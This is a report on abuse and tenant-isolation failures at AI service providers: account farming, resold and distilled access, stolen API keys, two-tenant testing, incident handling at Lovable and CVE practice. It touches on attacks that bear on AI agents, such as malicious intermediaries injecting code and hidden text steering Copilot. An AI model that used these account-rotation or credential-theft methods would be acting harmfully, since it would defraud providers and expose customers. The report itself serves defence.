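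Stripe has given different estimates of how common the problem is. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, linked more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people with several accounts. A Stripe representative interviewed in Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent-native world* put the share at about 7 per cent. Stripe's *Abuse prevention* also uses "one in six", but for a different measure, registrations by people Stripe already knew as abusers. Even at 7 per cent, the abuse is a serious cost for a service that pays for every trial. At one large AI company mentioned in the interview, only 4 per cent of trials led to a paid plan. If each trial cost that company $8, it would spend $200 on trials for every paying customer.

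Much of this abuse is automated. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service over three years, from 251 internet addresses. Some abusers resell what they collect. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at Kilo Code, a coding service, where attackers created thousands of accounts for the free credits, then sold the accounts or resold model access through them.

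People can also avoid paying without using a free allowance. Bakouch describes customers who run up thousands of dollars of use during a month and never pay the invoice. The cap on unsettled use limits that loss.

### Shared and resold access

Sharing a subscription gets around a usage limit differently, because other people can use it while one person is asleep. Claude subscriptions have a limit that resets every five hours. A developer who works office hours might use ten of those periods in a week, out of more than 33. A group in different time zones, or an agent left running, could use them all.

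Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, citing account sharing, the resale of access and people who ran Claude around the clock (VentureBeat, *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*). Willison (2025) quotes its estimate that the limits would affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. Under the new limits, most customers on the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 a week. A week has only 168 hours, so an agent could still run day and night. Weekly limits remain in 2026, although Anthropic raised them by half for two months (*Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

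Resale has since become easier to set up. Hou and colleagues found 513 public software projects that turn free access to AI products into a general-purpose interface for other programs. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93 per cent of them dated from 2026. About a fifth of the 1,588 routes traced could choose among several accounts or rotate between them, which combines their allowances. The study shows what the code can do, but not how much traffic it carries. Interest was uneven, as the median project had one star on GitHub and ten projects had 89 per cent of all the stars.

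People can get free use from public chatbots as well as from trials. Hou and colleagues cite a project that used the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as a coding model. If Tenant B puts a chatbot for candidates on its website, strangers could use it for coding at B's expense. That chatbot needs its own small budget and a cap on the length of its answers.

Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, but 27 had no rule about holding several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly. Switchyard should state such a rule plainly. Otherwise it will have trouble justifying a suspension to a customer who opened a second account in good faith.

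The largest documented networks were allegedly used to collect training data rather than to get cheap chat. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary developer could easily produce, so a per-account limit would have caught little. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed requests for copying Claude with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

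Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It also uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports, which gives it a reason to stress the scale. Still, any provider can use the signals it lists for linking accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times.

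### What buyers of resold access receive

Resold access can be poor value even at a large discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers, comparing the answers with the patterns typical of known models, and 11 failed. One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5, but the answers matched a small open model. This kind of test can show only that a match is probable.

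The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 83.82 per cent to about 37 per cent. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not predict better answers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

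The reseller can also read every prompt the buyer sends. The danger is greater with an agent, because it acts on the responses it receives. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a test of 428 such intermediaries in which nine inserted malicious code and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. Buyers whose requests reach the model provider through the same reseller's key may also be able to detect one another's cached prompts, as Sun and colleagues showed. An employee of A who buys cheap access to save the firm money could therefore expose its clients' ledgers.

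### Paid subscriptions in outside programs

The most disputed cases involve paying customers. A Claude subscription includes Claude Code, but many developers preferred other coding programs, such as the open-source OpenCode. These programs used the customer's subscription and identified themselves to Anthropic as Claude Code, until Anthropic blocked them in January 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said that outside programs caused faults that the company couldn't diagnose and that users blamed on the model. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company was reversing those bans.

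Google took similar action in February against customers who connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to its coding platform Antigravity. Google's Varun Mohan said that "malicious usage" had badly slowed the service for others, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*. He acknowledged that some customers hadn't known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access. Some customers said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google said it had blocked only their access to Antigravity.

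Anthropic's policy changed several times that year:

- In February it published terms that limited subscription credentials to its own programs, according to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*.
- In April it sent OpenClaw users to its metered service or to extra paid credits. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* describes the plan that followed in May, a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 at full metered prices.
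- On 15 June, the day the plan was due to start, Anthropic paused it. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that outside programs would continue to draw on the ordinary subscription limits.
- On 7 October it added monthly credits for its metered services to some plans and left the subscription limits as they were.

Critics see these rules as commercial. The customers were using their own accounts and reading nobody else's data. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile" and accused Anthropic of trying to force developers into Claude Code. VentureBeat noted that Google had not presented its own action as a security matter. OpenCode's creator said he was working with OpenAI to let its subscribers use their plans in OpenCode, which suggests that a provider can allow this if it wants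 to.

The providers reply that a flat price works only if most customers use much less than the maximum. Suppose 100 people each pay Switchyard $200 a month. If 95 of them use $100 worth of computing and five use $1,000 worth, the cost is $14,500 and Switchyard makes money. If outside programs that run all night raise the number of heavy users to 15, the cost is $23,500 and Switchyard loses $3,500. It must raise the price for everybody, slow the service or restrict the heavy users. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* describes this kind of pressure on Anthropic's flat rates.

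The critics are right that this is mostly a dispute about price, and "malicious" is a poor word for paying customers who didn't know the rule. But heavy use harms other customers when capacity is short, so a provider is entitled to limit it. The fairest way is to limit how much each customer uses. If Switchyard charges for model tokens at its gateway, as GitHub now does for Copilot, it hardly matters which program sent the request. Switchyard's one security reason to care about outside programs is that they hold the customer's credential. It can offer them a separate credential with its own budget, which the customer can cancel without losing the account.

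### Stolen keys and accounts

Someone who steals another customer's key can get past their own usage limit by using the owner's allowance, which may be unlimited. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in August that an attacker had taken one of its keys in March and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. A fault in an internal tool had silently turned off the sign-in check, leaving the tool open to the internet.

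METR had the credits for free. The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens* reports that METR therefore had no natural spending ceiling, and that its staff were used to odd error messages about limits. An organisation with free credits needs a cap as much as one that pays, because it gets no invoice that would reveal the theft.

Customers who do pay can learn of a theft too late to prevent a large bill. In February 2026, thieves used a Gemini API key belonging to three developers in Mexico, whose usual bill was $180 a month. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the thieves ran up the $82,000 in two days and that, according to the developers, Google offered no reduction. Charges were growing by about $1,700 an hour, so a hard cap would have protected the developers far better than an alert.

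Stolen credentials for AI services are plentiful. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed a free sample of data that criminals had collected from 5,871 infected computers. The sample contained 24 working keys for AI services and 561 sign-in credentials for Anthropic, 164 of them unexpired. A stolen session lets the thief in without a password or a second sign-in step, so stronger passwords don't help. Okta recommends spending caps, lists of permitted network addresses and short-lived access tokens. It also supports binding sessions to one device, which few websites yet do.

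Switchyard should give every new key a modest cap by default, since customers who never open the settings page need it most. It should compare each key's spending with that key's history and, when spending jumps, pause the key before contacting the owner. The warning should go to an address that the thief can't change from inside the account. Revoking a key must also stop any tasks started with it, or an agent could keep spending for hours. Okta notes that some AI providers already sign out affected users and remove their payment cards when they detect this kind of theft.

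### How checks go wrong

Okta reports that Anthropic began asking some new customers in April 2026 for a government identity document and a live photograph. This makes a second account much harder to open, but it excludes people who have no such document or won't share one. Somebody must also protect the collected documents and photographs. Okta favours requiring a passkey, a credential that the user's device creates and keeps. It has seen no passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks, but it concedes that requiring one won't stop a determined person from opening another account.

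A less intrusive approach is to look for links between accounts. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* suggests watching for the same phone number, payment card or device on several accounts, and for many sign-ups from one network in a short time. Ten new recruiters at Tenant B who sign up from the office on the same morning with the company card would match several of these signals, and students in a university building might too.

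| Check | What it limits | Honest people it may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Card or phone number | Cheap repeat sign-ups | People without a card, or families who share one |
| Identity document | Repeat sign-ups by one person | People without papers, or unwilling to show them |
| Shared network or device | Accounts opened in batches | Offices, universities, shared computers |
| Location and simultaneous use | Shared logins | Travellers, and owners of agents that run overnight |
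| Ceiling for a whole organisation | Extra accounts within one customer | Staff whose colleagues have used up the pool |

The rarer abuse is, the more often a flag is wrong. Suppose a rule catches 90 per cent of abusers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest people. Among 10,000 sign-ups of which one in six is abusive, it flags about 1,500 abusers and 167 honest people, so 90 per cent of its flags are right. If only one sign-up in a hundred is abusive, the same rule flags 90 abusers and 198 honest people, so most of its flags are wrong. A provider can't assume a vendor's filter will be as accurate on the provider's sign-ups as it was on the vendor's.

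Stripe's page gives a precision of 95 per cent for blocked trials, so about 27,500 of the 550,000 blocked trials would have come from honest people. A person wrongly flagged by one business may also have trouble at others, because Stripe draws on past abuse across its whole network and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies.

Another problem with location signals is that they can single out people by where they live. According to Okta, Anthropic developed a way to detect abuse from Asian time zones and later said it would remove the method. Location is also weak evidence for a hosted agent, because the agent runs in a data centre while its owner sleeps or travels. A limit on simultaneous tasks does not depend on guessing who is behind the account.

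Since errors are unavoidable, the first response should be mild. A customer on Google's forum argues, in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, that bans punish subscribers with real payment cards, while large-scale abusers open new free accounts. He asks for temporary rate limits instead. The price of extra accounts supports his argument, since the owner of fifty free accounts pays only $0.10 to replace each banned one, while an honest subscriber can lose months of work.

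When several free accounts appear to belong to one person, Switchyard can make them share one allowance instead of closing them. If the accounts actually belong to two housemates, each gets half as much free use until they verify themselves. B's ten recruiters would get one organisation account with a shared limit, which is probably what they wanted. Suspension makes sense for clear fraud after a person has reviewed the case, but the customer should still be able to appeal and export their files. Someone who can prove that a thief used their account should get it back, with the stolen sessions closed and the charges under review.

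## How are isolation failures found, reported and fixed?

The best tool for finding isolation failures is a second account, which is also useful to free riders. Check Point found the shared clipboard in ChatGPT by writing a value from one account and reading it from another. AppSec Labs, a testing firm, warns clients on its *SaaS penetration testing* service page that nobody can test isolation from inside one tenant. It asks for two tenants, with an account for each role in both.

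### Testing with two tenants

Switchyard can run this test on itself with two invented tenants, Red and Blue:

1. Give Red and Blue an administrator, an ordinary user and a guest each.
2. Store one item of every type in Blue, such as a document, a memory note, a conversation, a trace and a connector. Put a different random string, the marker, in each item.
3. Read every item as Blue. If Blue can't open an item either, a refusal to Red proves nothing.
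4. Sign in as Red and try to read, change and delete each item through every interface, including document search, previews, exports and the agent's tools.
5. Search everything Red received for Blue's markers, and check that Blue's items haven't changed.
6. Swap the tenants, then repeat for every role and for a visitor who hasn't signed in.

The fourth step covers only the interfaces on its list, so Switchyard should generate that list from the server's own code and block any release that contains an operation without a test. With 300 operations, three roles and two directions, the test makes 1,800 requests, which takes minutes. The test should also call the agent's tools directly. If it only asked Red's agent for Blue's files, the model might decline, and its refusal would hide a missing check.

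Some faults appear only when the platform is busy. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 needed a cancelled request and a reused connection, so a test that sent one request at a time would have missed it. Switchyard should therefore run many Red and Blue sessions at once and cancel some of them midway. Rare faults also take many requests to find. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a run of 100 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000.

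Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* recommends repeating an isolation review before every major release, because new features and small departures from the design weaken the separation over time, which Wiz calls isolation drift. Switchyard can run an automated two-tenant test after every release, major or not, because the test takes few resources.

### Reviewing the design with PEACH

A two-tenant test finds a missing check, but it can pass on a platform where one stolen key would give access to everything. Finding that weakness requires a design review. Wiz published a method for such reviews, PEACH, after its researchers found several cross-tenant flaws in cloud services. According to Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications*, the industry had no common language for tenant isolation and no baseline for what a provider should do.

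Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* describes how to review the isolation between tenants. The reviewer lists every interface that customers touch, judges how complex each one is, and notes whether tenants share it or have their own copies. The reviewer then identifies what separates the tenants, such as virtual machines, containers or encryption keys, and uses five factors to check how well the provider has built that separation.

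Wiz's worked example is ChaosDB, a flaw it found in 2021 in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's database service. Customers could run code in the service using a notebook, a web page for writing and running programs, and the flaw could have exposed other customers' databases.

| Factor | What the reviewer checks | Gap in Cosmos DB in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Each tenant and machine has only the rights it needs | A customer's virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate |
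| Encryption | Each tenant's data has its own key | A shared key encrypted the tenants' API keys |
| Authentication | Each tenant's connection to the provider's control systems uses its own validated key | The service accepted a certificate without validating it |
| Connectivity | Machines can't contact one another without approval | Network limits applied only inside the container |
| Hygiene | No stray secrets, source code or other tenants' logs | The customer could reach unrelated certificates and keys |

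Wiz worked from outside and already knew how the attack had gone, so the five matching gaps don't show that a review would have found them beforehand. The comparison is still useful to Switchyard because an agent's sandbox resembles that notebook. Wiz considers containers usually adequate for simple interfaces, such as forms, but not for complex ones.

Fixing the gaps from one incident doesn't rule out others. In November 2025, Wiz found another route into the same database service. *CosmosEscape* describes how a customer's query could escape its restrictions and run code on a gateway that many customers shared. From there, the researchers reached a signing key that could retrieve the access key of any account on the service. The privilege and hygiene factors cover this kind of shared secret.

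Many providers rely on penetration tests, hiring specialists to attack the system for a limited time. Wiz's *Cloud penetration testing* calls such a test a point-in-time assessment, because a new role or trust rule can open an attack path after the testers leave. A test that uses only one account can't check isolation between customers, and one that avoids heavy traffic will miss timing faults. Penetration testers are better than automated tests at combining several small weaknesses, as the Cosmos DB researchers did, so a provider needs both.

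### Noticing a failure after release

Switchyard can detect some failures from its own records if it logs, for every access, who asked, which tenant they belong to, which item they received and who owns it.

| Time | Caller's tenant | Item | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | Invoice 17 | A | Allowed |
| 10:03 | A | CV 88 | B | Refused |
| 10:04 | A | CV 91 | B | Allowed |

The access at 10:04 should raise an alarm immediately, unless B has shared that CV or a support engineer had permission to open it. One refusal, like the one at 10:03, may come from a mistyped link, but hundreds from one account suggest somebody is looking for a gap in the isolation.

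The owner in the log must come from the stored item. If Switchyard copied the owner from the request, a false tenant label would produce a log in which everything matched. Document search needs the same logging, with one entry for each passage it returns. The log should hold identifiers and not the text, or it becomes another copy of the customers' data.

Planted false credentials can reveal thefts that the log misses. Switchyard could put realistic API keys that open nothing in the files of an invented tenant and in its own internal systems, with a different key in each place to identify the source of a leak. No legitimate program has a reason to use these keys, so any attempt to use one means that somebody has read the place where it was stored. Switchyard shouldn't plant keys in real customers' files, because an agent that finds one may try it and cause a false alarm. The method won't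 detect a thief who copies CVs and ignores the keys.

### Why a provider may be unable to prove that nobody used a flaw

After fixing a flaw, providers often announce that they found no evidence of exploitation. The value of that statement depends on whether exploitation would have left evidence. For example, Google's logs didn't record the change that Varonis made in Dialogflow, so searching them would not have shown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

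Logs also expire. If Switchyard keeps them for 30 days and a flaw was open for 76, the logs from the first 46 days are gone. Some thefts look like normal use. An attacker who obtained a Cosmos DB account's key could have connected with it just as the owner does, and the only clue might be an unfamiliar network address.

Microsoft said in its statement on CosmosEscape, which Wiz reprints, that it reviewed access logs extensively and found no unauthorised activity beyond the researchers' own. It also said that "no customer data was accessed", a stronger claim. That may well be true, but customers can't check it because the published statement doesn't give the period or the systems the logs covered.

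After ChaosDB, Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021) told customers they could check their diagnostic logs for unusual addresses if they had turned those logs on. Customers without logs had to rely on Microsoft's account. Microsoft notified customers whom the researchers' activity might have affected and told the rest that it had no evidence of outside access to their keys. Switchyard should notify everyone whom a flaw exposed unless its logs are good enough to rule out access. It should also let tenants export their own access logs as they accumulate. SecurityBuzz's *CosmosEscape Flaw Could Have Exposed Every Azure Cosmos DB Account* likewise suggests that customers keep logs outside the affected service and plan for limited access to the provider's evidence.

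### Lovable: a valid report closed as intended behaviour

Lovable is a service that builds websites and apps from a conversation with an AI model. In April 2026, a researcher known as weezerOSINT wrote on X that anyone with a free account could read other customers' source code, database credentials, AI conversations and customer data. According to Хакер's *В Lovable нашли баг, дающий доступ к чужим чатам* (2026), this took five requests and no hacking skill. The server returned a project without checking that it belonged to the person asking, a flaw called broken object-level authorization.

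The conversations were especially sensitive because people paste error messages, business plans and passwords into them. Lovable says that the fault affected only projects marked public, and that a reader needed the project's link. But many customers thought "public" meant that visitors could use the finished app, whereas Lovable had originally meant that anyone could also read the code and the whole conversation behind it. At first, only customers on a paid plan could make projects private.

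Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) says that in March 2025 the company stopped its API from returning the code and conversations of public projects, and that by November every new project was private by default. On 3 February 2026, a server change undid the protection for public projects. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* quotes the company's explanation that this happened while it was unifying its permissions. A test that used one customer's account to request the conversation from another customer's public project, and expected a refusal, would have caught this change that day.

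Researchers noticed the fault within three weeks. Lovable takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for other firms and checks incoming reports. The first report arrived on 22 February, and weezerOSINT's followed on 3 March. HackerOne's reviewers closed them all without passing them to Lovable's security team, because Lovable's guidance still described public conversations as intended behaviour. The fault stayed open for 57 days after the first report.

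Lovable's public account then changed twice in two days. On 20 April, Lovable (2026) wrote on X, "We did not suffer a data breach", blamed unclear documentation, and called the visibility of public code intentional. Later that day it admitted accidentally reopening access to conversations, and attributed the closed reports to HackerOne's reviewers. On 22 April it apologised, accepted that its outdated guidance had misled the reviewers, and listed source code alongside conversations as part of the fault. HackerOne declined to comment until it had finished an internal review, according to Хакер.

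The researcher also claimed that Lovable had protected new projects and left old ones open, because the server refused a request for a project from April but returned an older one by the same developer. Lovable's history suggests that the server may instead have refused the request because the April project was private, as new projects were by then. Either way, owners of older projects remained exposed.

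Lovable says it fixed the fault within two hours of the public report. Sifted's *Lovable denies mass data breach* (2026) reports that the company first responded several hours after the researcher's post, so Lovable may be counting from when it noticed the post. The company then made nearly all old public projects private and began reviewing which ones strangers had viewed. It also started retraining HackerOne's reviewers and plans to update their guidance whenever a product change affects access to data. These changes don't invalidate database passwords that someone has already copied, so owners of exposed projects should replace any credentials that appeared in their code or conversations.

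Switchyard could add a rule that any report showing one tenant reading another's content goes to an engineer, even if the guidance calls the behaviour intended. Several independent reports of the same "intended" behaviour are also a sign that customers don't want it.

### Vulnerability, intended behaviour or out of scope

How a provider classifies a report usually determines whether it fixes the problem, pays the researcher and tells customers. AI coding platforms disagree most about settings that customers control. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found sensitive data in public apps on several platforms. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that it was "expected behavior" for public apps to be reachable and that customers could change the setting with one click. That is a fair answer if customers understand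 the setting, but Lovable's customers had not understood theirs.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the platform's AI model built the app. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that two employees of Replit, a competitor, had scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found 170 that exposed their users' data through badly configured databases. One of the employees had told Lovable about an affected app and said the company replied that there was no issue. The US National Vulnerability Database nevertheless listed the finding.

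Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* found the same weakness in a larger scan, where 24,664 of 34,545 apps returned database records without a sign-in. Some of those records may be public on purpose, such as a restaurant's menu, so the 7,403 sites with readable email addresses are better evidence of harm. Lovable called this a wider problem with how Supabase customers set up their databases. But customers who can't program can't write row-level security rules, so a platform that builds the database connection should turn them on itself.

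GitHub's reward policy for Copilot is unusually explicit about which reports qualify. GitHub excludes reports that show only that hidden text can influence Copilot's output, but accepts them if the hidden text exposes another tenant's data or bypasses a required confirmation. Getting more use than one has paid for is also ineligible, and GitHub's support staff handle it as abuse, but using up another organisation's allowance does qualify.

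| Reported behaviour | Provider's classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable: strangers could read public projects' conversations | Intended, then an accidental regression | Fixed after publicity |
| Replit: strangers could open public apps | Expected behaviour | Customer changes the setting |
| GitHub Copilot: a customer gets unpaid use | Billing matter, not a security flaw | Support staff handle it |
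| VS Code: subagents ran on costly models for free | Outside the security team's scope | Public bug report, later a limit |
| AWS Code Interpreter: name lookups left the sandbox | Not a defect | New documentation, later a block |
| Azure SRE Agent: access to other tenants' agents | Critical vulnerability | Fixed, with a CVE number |

GitHub's boundary between billing and security is reasonable because people can still submit the excluded reports elsewhere. "Intended behaviour" falls short as an answer because it describes the provider's design, not what customers believed they had agreed to.

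### Why many flaws in hosted services have no CVE number

The CVE catalogue developed around software that customers install, where they use a flaw's CVE number to identify the update they need. For years, the rules applied the same purpose to hosted services. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw only if customers or others had to act. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), providers reasoned that customers with nothing to install needed no further information to stay safe.

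Researchers objected that customers need to know about past exposure as well as future updates. Wiz's *Increasing transparency in cloud security* complained that nobody expected cloud providers to share the flaws they had found and repaired. A commentator quoted by IT Brief New Zealand said of CosmosEscape that providers typically fix such flaws quietly and customers often can't tell whether they were exposed. Customers who don't know about a flaw won't replace passwords it may have revealed.

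The rules changed in 2024, and Microsoft began assigning CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action. It acknowledged that some customers didn't want to spend time on these notices and added a filter for them. Google Cloud made a similar commitment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. In July 2026, Google Cloud assigned a CVE number to a critical flaw it had already fixed, which could have let an attacker take over other tenants' code repositories, according to its *Security bulletins*.

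The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid numbering authorities from refusing a flaw a CVE number only because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. They recommend a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm. They also usually treat a default setting with surprising security effects as a vulnerability, a rule that might have covered Lovable's original default of making projects public.

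Gaps remain for several reasons:

- A number for a harmful flaw is a recommendation, not a requirement, and the supplier usually decides first. If a flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide. But nobody outside can ask about a flaw that the provider found and fixed privately.
- Microsoft and Google promised numbers only for critical flaws. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* described flaws in the reporting tool Looker Studio that had allowed unauthorised access to data. Google rated them High, and the entry gives no CVE number.
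- A report that a provider classes as intended behaviour or a billing matter may never reach the people who assign numbers.

A count of CVE entries for agent platforms therefore partly measures how openly each provider reports, and a platform with ten entries may be safer than one with none. Counting only entries tagged as flaws in purely hosted services also gives an incomplete total, because the rules forbid the tag when customers can run the product themselves. A search for the tag should miss the Dify flaws, although three of them could affect other customers of Dify's cloud service. Incomplete reporting also weakens OWASP's ranking of risks, which based a quarter of its weighting on public vulnerability databases.

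### The duty to tell affected customers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, imposes duties whether or not a flaw has a CVE number. It defines a personal data breach as a security failure, even an accidental one, that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. So when Lovable denied a breach, the legal question was whether customers who left a project public had authorised the disclosure, not whether anybody had hacked the company.

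Tenant B would normally be the *controller* of candidates' CVs, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Switchyard would be its *processor*, which handles the data on B's behalf. Switchyard must tell B about a breach without undue delay. B must then notify its data-protection authority, within 72 hours of learning of the breach where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, B must also tell the candidates. B can't judge that risk without knowing which CVs were exposed, so it depends on Switchyard's access logs.

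### What to ask before signing

Certificates answer only part of a customer's questions. Lovable pointed to its independent security audit on the day it admitted the fault, as The Stack reported. IDC (2026) advises buyers to ask vendors to show where they enforce tenant isolation instead of accepting a policy document. For more detailed questions, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) covers tenant isolation and logging for AI systems, and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Recommended cyber security contract clauses for cloud services* covers contracts. A customer of an agent platform could start with these:

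- Which parts do we share with other customers, and what separates us in each?
- Do you run a two-tenant test after every release, and may we see the latest result?
- Do your access logs record the tenant and the item, how long do you keep them, and can we export ours?
- Will you tell us about a flaw that exposed our data if you find no evidence that anyone used it?
- Which outside vendors treat all your customers as one account?
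- If we report a fault in billing or isolation, who reads the report?

A large customer can write the answers into the contract. A small firm usually has to accept standard terms, but it can ask permission to open two trial accounts, put an invented document in one and look for it from the other.
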